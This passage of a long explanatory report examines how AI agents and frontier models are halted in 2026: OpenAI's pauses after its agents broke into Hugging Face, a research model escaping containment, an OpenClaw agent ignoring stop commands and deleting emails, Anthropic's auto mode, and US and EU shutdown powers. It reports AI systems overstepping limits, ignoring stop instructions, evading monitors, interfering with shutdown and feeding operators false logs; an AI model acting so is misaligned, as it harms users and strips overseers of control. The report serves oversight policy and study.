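OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly after the July halt. It then reviewed each training job, test or other computing task (a "workload") to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments before other work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

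| What OpenAI halted | When the halt began | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking test behind the break-in | 19–20 July | Still disabled in late August |
| The research model that drove the break-in | 23–25 July | No restart announced |
| Inference that could run code or reach the internet | Soon after the incident | Workload by workload |
| Astra work without the stricter controls | 7 August | As each workload met the controls |
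| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Not disclosed; August, according to Marill | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not disclosed | 28 August |

Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI carried out smaller-scale training and tests to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted two days later and attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements. OpenAI did not name a measurable standard that the run had to meet. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

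Reviewing workloads separately is sensible because harmless work doesn't have to wait for the most dangerous job to become safe. But it also makes the restart hard for outsiders to judge, since there was no single decision to resume to examine.

Also on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later. The release did not depend on the largest training run, which was for future versions of the model.

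OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users could have Astra review code for security flaws but not build exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, so that the monitoring system could halt a suspicious task.

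The evidence that Astra was safe enough is mixed. In a simulation of the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, however, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. Evading them would bypass the 30-minute rule, which requires proof that an alarm is false only after an alarm has gone off.

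### The next alarm

On 20 September, another internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

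It is unclear whether this alert had the priority that starts the 30-minute clock. If it did, the run continued for about two hours too long. In June, staff had judged that no stop was needed, but this time the system OpenAI had built to stop the run for them didn't work. The automatic pause in the training guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later might not have helped either, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and somebody had acknowledged this one.

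OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. This time it stated some restart conditions in advance. It would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It also decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 卜 reports. It announced this on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

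### Who decided?

OpenAI has not named who ordered these halts or approved the restarts. Its written framework gives such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI put its investigation and fixes through its usual safety reviews, which include the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. But in August it was still promising clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that staff had been unsure about this in July.

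OpenAI also has not disclosed whether anyone objected to restarting. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. His account is second-hand, and researchers could have been worried about a problem without opposing a particular restart.

### Did the written threshold work?

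On the favourable reading, OpenAI set a threshold years in advance and held back when a model came close to it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. OpenAI paused some of the Astra work 25 days before it concluded that the model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, the work could have continued under weaker controls for most of August.

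The halts were expensive too, though OpenAI gave no total. Forlini reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. The delays to research may well have cost far more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety.

Sceptics can reply that OpenAI also decided when it had reached the Critical threshold. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the break-in itself appeared to show Critical ability, but OpenAI later named Astra as the first model to reach that level. Yet OpenAI's own technical report describes the incident as a demonstration that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI might answer that many agents did this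 by sharing their discoveries, while the threshold concerns what one model can do. That answer is reasonable, but a company with a release to protect is badly placed to be the only judge of it.

The August pause was also fairly narrow, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* observes, and work on customer products continued throughout. The company had other reasons to appear careful, since it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026) and US lawmakers were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The halt was no less real for these mixed motives, but they make it harder to predict what the company would do without outside scrutiny.

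The threshold led directly to the Astra restrictions of 7 August, but it explains less of the rest. The July halts were a response to a break-in, and the two-week training pause may have started before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. The sceptics' case is strongest on the restarts, because OpenAI set the requirements and judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report, but OpenAI has not said that it needed any outside body's approval to resume training.

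## Who can stop an agent while it is working?

OpenAI could halt its own runaway agents because it owned the model and ran the systems around it. Most businesses that use agents control only part of this setup. Another company owns the model, a third may own the computers, and neither is likely to notice when an agent gets an ordinary task wrong.

For example, a sales manager at a furniture wholesaler with a late shipment might tell an agent to email 600 customers their new delivery dates and to change the date in each customer's record. The agent's program runs on a rented server and can use the sales mailbox and the customer database. After about 200 customers, the manager notices that the agent is giving everyone the wrong month.

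### Four people who could step in

At least four people could stop the agent, and what they can see of its work differs greatly. The times below are rough and leave out the delay in reaching each person, which can be much longer.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can see | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the sales manager) | The session she started | The agent's messages and the actions it lists | Seconds |
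| Deployer's administrator | Any of the company's agents, and their access to email and data | Logs of all the agents' actions, if the company keeps them | Seconds to an hour or so, depending on the method |
| Model provider | The model's replies to this company, or to everyone | Text going into and out of the model, as far as the contract allows | The agent's next step |
| Cloud host | The server, or the company's whole account | Computing use and network traffic, but not usually the content | Minutes |

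The manager is the most likely to spot the mistake because she knows the right dates. But she has the narrowest control, and closing her laptop would probably not stop the agent, which runs on a server.

The administrator can do far more. Software firms sell dashboards for this job, such as Agent 365, which Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) describes as a "control plane" for a company's agents. But he couldn't tell from a log of 200 routine emails that the month should have been November, not October, so somebody has to call him.

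If the model provider refuses the wholesaler's requests, the agent cannot choose its next step unless its program switches automatically to a rival's model, as some do. The cloud host can switch off the agent's server whatever model the agent uses. But if the host suspends the whole account, the wholesaler may also lose its website and order system. Neither company has any reason to check the wholesaler's delivery dates, so in practice stopping the agent in this case is up to the manager and the administrator.

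### How each kind of stop works

When the manager interrupts the session with a stop control, the program stops calling the model for further steps. Typing "stop" into the chat may just give the model more text to process, and the agent then stops only if the model responds correctly.

Ending the process is more forceful. The administrator tells the server's operating system to close the agent's program, which works even if the chat window has frozen. But the program may have started other programs that keep running, and many servers automatically restart a program that closes unexpectedly. The administrator has to stop those other programs and prevent the restart, or the agent may be running again within a minute.

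The administrator can also revoke the agent's credentials for the mailbox and the database, without having to find every copy of the agent. This can be slow because many services issue temporary keys and accept them until they expire, which may take an hour. And if the agent is using the manager's own account, revoking its access locks her out too. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. A separate identity would let the administrator cut off one agent without disturbing anyone else.

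Quarantine suits a case where nobody yet understands what went wrong, because it leaves the agent's program and records intact for someone to investigate.

Limits work without anyone watching. A step limit ends a session after a set number of actions, much as a circuit breaker does at a set cost. Both are good at catching an agent stuck in a loop, but much worse at catching a harmful action that takes only one step, such as deleting a database. They wouldn't help the wholesaler either, because the job needs at least 1,200 actions, an email and a record change for each customer, and a limit high enough to let it finish would also let the agent misinform all 600. A rule that paused the job after the first ten customers so that the manager could check the results would have caught the error before it reached the other 590.

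### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

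Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that *Quoting Summer Yue* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

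According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during context compaction. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. In this case, the summary apparently left out her instruction. The program had no separate lock on deletion, so that instruction was the only safeguard.

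This is one person's account of one agent, and sources differ on the damage. The database entry describes an attempt to delete emails and gives no total. But the sequence of events is easy to believe. Yue had full authority over her own inbox, wanted to stop the agent, and understood AI far better than most users, but she was in a different room from the computer running it. If the agent had been running on a company server, she would have needed to find an administrator. She might have been able to cut off its access to the mailbox from her phone, depending on how she had connected it, but that is hard to think of while emails are disappearing.

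### Stopping halfway

Even when an agent stops quickly, it can leave work unfinished and records inconsistent. For each customer, the wholesaler's agent sends an email and then changes the record. If the manager interrupts it between those two steps for customer 200, that customer has an email that doesn't match the database, and another 400 customers have received no email. If a colleague later restarts the task from the beginning, the first 200 will get a second email.

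Databases partly remedy this by letting a programmer group several changes into a transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. An interruption partway through a transaction leaves the old data in place, but transactions that have already finished stay in effect. Restoring last night's copy of the database would undo them, but it would also erase this morning's orders, so the administrator would rather reverse the agent's changes one by one. He can do that only if the program recorded each change along with the value it replaced.

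The manager has to send corrections for the emails, so she needs an accurate list of who received what. The program should update that list as it sends each email, because it can't do so after someone kills it.

A safe stop for this agent might have two stages. First, the administrator blocks outgoing email and database changes, which prevents further harm within moments. Then he or the manager goes through the list and decides whether to undo the work or finish it by hand. Letting the agent clean up its own work would be unwise, because they no longer trust it.

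Sometimes there is no time for this. If an agent is sending customer records to a stranger, each extra second does more harm than an untidy database would, and the administrator should cut everything at once. But if a payment has left one account and not yet reached another, stopping may be worse than waiting for the transfer to finish. The people who set up an agent know which kind of task they are giving it, so they can decide beforehand how it should be stopped.

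### How often people interrupt agents

The best figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic used a privacy-protecting tool to analyse millions of interactions, some in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and others through the API that outside companies use to build its models into their own software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

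Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's reply.

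These findings are consistent, because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they need to interrupt less than users who let the agent run and step in once it has gone wrong. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that experienced users are more cautious, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up early.

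The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people watch a screen for 45 minutes, so on the longest jobs the user is probably doing something else when a problem starts. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) notes that among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That drop is welcome if the agent is making fewer mistakes, but people may also be getting out of the habit of watching it.

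The agent can also stop itself. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic's comparison covered the most complex tasks, so the ratio may not hold for simple ones. These pauses help when an instruction is ambiguous, but they would not have saved Yue's emails, because an agent that has lost an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

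None of these figures measures how often an interruption came in time, or how often someone tried to stop an agent and couldn't. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger; a user may have remembered a missing detail. Programmers are also unusual because they generally keep old versions of their files and can undo an agent's changes, while the wholesaler can't unsend 200 emails.

### When software does the stopping

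By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks on individual actions switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Where the prompts remained, users approved 97% of them, often without much reading, but they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. People seem more willing to scrutinize a whole task than each of its many steps.

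On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action the agent requests and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent can then look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This is a better limit than a cap on steps because it depends on what the agent is trying to do.

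The classifier can act faster than any person. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is encouraging, but a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

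Auto mode wouldn't have helped the wholesaler much, because the manager had asked for the emails and an email with the wrong month looks like one with the right month. An automatic check is good at recognising actions that are dangerous in general, but a person who knows the task still has to notice when an ordinary action is wrong. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

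### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act gives this person some legal backing, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The requirement therefore covers the condition in which a half-finished job is left, as well as the button itself. The Article also requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

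Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to monitor the system in use. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 14 provides the technical ability to stop the system, while Article 26 gives overseers the authority to stop it and the deployer a duty to do so in such cases.

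The Act sets no deadline for stopping the system. Article 26 also doesn't specify which employee decides to suspend it, so a company could give its overseers a button that stops single sessions and let only a director suspend the whole system. An agent that only emails customers about furniture would probably fall outside both Articles anyway.

Both were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, deployers depend mostly on their contracts and on what their suppliers choose to build. Governments also have powers to order a halt from outside the company.

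### Microsoft's two answers

Microsoft has proposed to work on both the model and the systems around it. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). It would also count any breach of the rules as a failure, which matters because an agent might otherwise complete its task by breaking one. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

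If a model accepts shutdown, every other way of stopping it becomes easier. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and a developer can't be sure that training has produced that behaviour. Agents have sometimes interfered with monitoring or shutdown, so the stop mechanism must be one they can't access or change.

Nadella made that case in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argues that companies can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code but can't do the same for a model's behaviour, and that a provider's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility for what the model does. He concludes that they should treat models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. He proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the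 authority over it" by keeping the controls on what a model can reach and do outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that one of Nadella's seven principles is an "emergency brake", which always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Yue's Mac mini had such a brake, but she couldn't reach it when she needed it. Revoking the agent's own credentials would also count as a brake for the wholesaler, as long as the agent couldn't issue itself new ones.

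Nadella is wary of relying on one model to watch another, which he thinks can produce "nested black boxes". That concern applies to Anthropic's auto mode, which depends on an automated classifier. But a company can use a classifier and also keep the ability to revoke an agent's key. The classifier can examine every action faster than a person could, and revoking the key works even if the classifier has missed something. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells tools for controlling agents, but the argument doesn't depend on whose tools a company buys.

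Under the proposal, the company decides who counts as "authorised". At the wholesaler, a strict rule would authorise only the administrator, which would protect the business from employees who panic. But the sales manager was the one who knew the delivery dates. If she can pause the session and only the administrator can cut off the accounts, she doesn't have to find him before the next email goes out, and a mistaken pause wastes a few minutes of the agent's time.

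## When can a government order a halt?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, which it had launched three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

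Congress had never passed a law for halting a dangerous AI model, so the department appears to have used an export law. Lawmakers have since proposed several replacements, the best known of which is the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What was the danger?

The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

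Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, in which case the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides showed officials that the jailbreak worked, and that they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, he said, so the government reluctantly turned to export controls. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Axios, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, reported that an unnamed official also said the administration had tried and failed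 to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The two sides therefore disagree about what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a technique that would let Fable both find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. That would be far more dangerous than pointing out known flaws. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon stood to lose from a halt, which makes its warning more credible, though it could still have misjudged the danger.

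The department published neither the order nor its reasons, which encouraged suspicion. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Officials may have been right about Anthropic's product even if they disliked the company, but outsiders could not check.

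### Does export law fit?

The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to both Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

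Export law can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's home country. Even so, Just Security calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, and Rozenshtein believes it was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Whether the law supports such an order depends on what exactly was being exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

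- **The model's weights.** They fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, since the model runs on servers under Anthropic's control. An order limited to the weights would mainly have affected foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Some of Fable's answers might qualify, but a ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.
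- **Any use of the model.** This matches the order as Anthropic described it, but has the weakest legal basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted the existing law was enough.

Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis plausible on its face. But Just Security describes the power to send these letters as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Public accounts of Fable's jailbreak concern hacking, so if the department relied on that power, it would have had to explain how the hacking was connected to such weapons.

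Even if the order was lawful, export law was a poor tool because it can keep a technology from foreigners but can't declare a product unsafe for everyone. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and so couldn't carry it out as written. If Anthropic had been able to check, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost access.

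Export officials have long risked both misses and false alarms. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, calls these under-controlling and over-controlling. The first lets rivals get dangerous technology, while the second causes American companies to lose revenue and foreign buyers to look elsewhere, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading at all, and would prefer that the United States regulate it at home.

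Reinsch thought Anthropic would most likely satisfy the government with more testing and stronger defences against hacking. But the company had to work out for itself what would be enough.

### What would the AI Kill Switch Act do?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a halt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The details below come from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

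The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

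Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
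- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad. The draft gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But these examples don't limit the definition, which sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that pursued an unintended goal for ten minutes and damaged nothing might qualify.

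The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would decide whether an incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its customers as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would check that the company had complied and report the order to Congress.

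Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the higher penalty could be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from that system. The penalty would deter the largest developers much less.

### An appeal that leaves the system off

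A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the system would stay off in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and no answer by then would count as a refusal.

This is a default stop on a much larger scale than the one in OpenAI's monitoring rules. Its advantage is that a busy agency couldn't switch a dangerous system back on by missing a deadline. But the department could keep a harmless system off for a week without answering the company's objections. The company would have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court.

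The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and has no clause on what a company must show before the department lifts it. The word "proportionate" might help a company argue in court that an old order no longer served its purpose. Otherwise the company would be in much the same position as Anthropic in June, trying to satisfy officials who had not committed to a standard. An order that lapsed unless officials renewed it would shift some of that burden to the government, though there is also a case for making restarts difficult.

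### Would it have worked in 2026?

The bill probably would not have allowed the Fable order. The secretary can order a halt only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, and a jailbreak that has not yet led to harm doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of covered incident. The draft does require the department to consider graduated measures for "credible risk", but that requirement is in the part about what companies must be able to do, not the part that grants the emergency power.

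The revenue test creates another gap. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, no new model would be covered until the January after its release at the earliest. The department could close this gap when updating the definitions, and a court might read "technology" to mean the whole Claude family.

The bill also may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents broke out during a structured test. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the bill therefore excludes the incidents that prompted lawmakers to act.

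The sponsors had a text by 13 July, so they can't have written it in response to the break-in, which Hugging Face reported three days later. Government lawyers could argue that the red-teaming exemption had stopped applying, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But they would still have to show that the bill covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

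The 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped much either. OpenAI stopped the test about eight days after the break-in, so a company that took the full 15 days could have reported the incident after it was over.

### Where the bills stand

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu had just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats and wanted Congress to pass it before the congressional term ended in January.

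In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because a single objection can block a request for unanimous consent, we can't tell much from this defeat about how the bill would do in an ordinary vote.

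Other senators were negotiating a broader law, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The law would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. A power to block models could cover a case like Fable's, where officials want to act before anyone has been hurt.

The Trump administration has built its own system for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing and notes that the administration had still not published the framework in October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

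### Europe and California

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a general-purpose model's provider to limit supply of the model, take it off the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

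If a provider refuses the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a discussion with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers binding. This process suits a dispute about a model's safeguards better than an emergency, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

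| | US export order, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | European Commission |
| What justifies it | National security; details not published | A covered incident that has already occurred | Necessity; a serious concern after evaluation, for added safeguards |
| What it can require | An end to foreign access | Anything from suspending an account to shutdown | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
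| What ends it | A decision by the department | Not stated | Not stated; binding promises can settle a case beforehand |

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He issued an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026, but such orders mainly direct the state's own agencies, so a standing power to shut down a private company's model would probably need a new law.

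### Could officials just cut the power?

A legal order works only if someone can carry it out. Anthropic could disable Fable within hours because it ran the model and was willing to obey. In their Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues consider what the US government could do if no such company existed. They rank the possible responses from the most precise to the crudest.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
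|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut its connections and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
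| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and shared data centres | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work. The firm's agent runs on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds its owner false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over adapted versions.

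The AI Kill Switch Act would do little here. The firm is probably far below the $500 million revenue threshold, and ordering the developer to halt the system wouldn't help because the developer has no way to stop it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI agent's electricity. The rules for the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere before they did.

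Officials would also have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than training sites. Data centres can also keep running without grid power, as they did on on-site backup power in two recent events that cut their grid connection.

The earlier steps may also fail together. A capable system could deceive the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out, so its operators might never learn that they needed to decide whether to shut it down.

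The paper's scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials facing the end of civilisation would probably ignore electricity law. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly move to other computers. Cutting the power probably wouldn't stop an agent that could. The legal obstacles may matter less than the paper suggests if the data centre's operator is honest and can be reached, since a credible telephone call might be enough. Anthropic obeyed the June order even though its legal basis was uncertain.

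### Who in government should decide?

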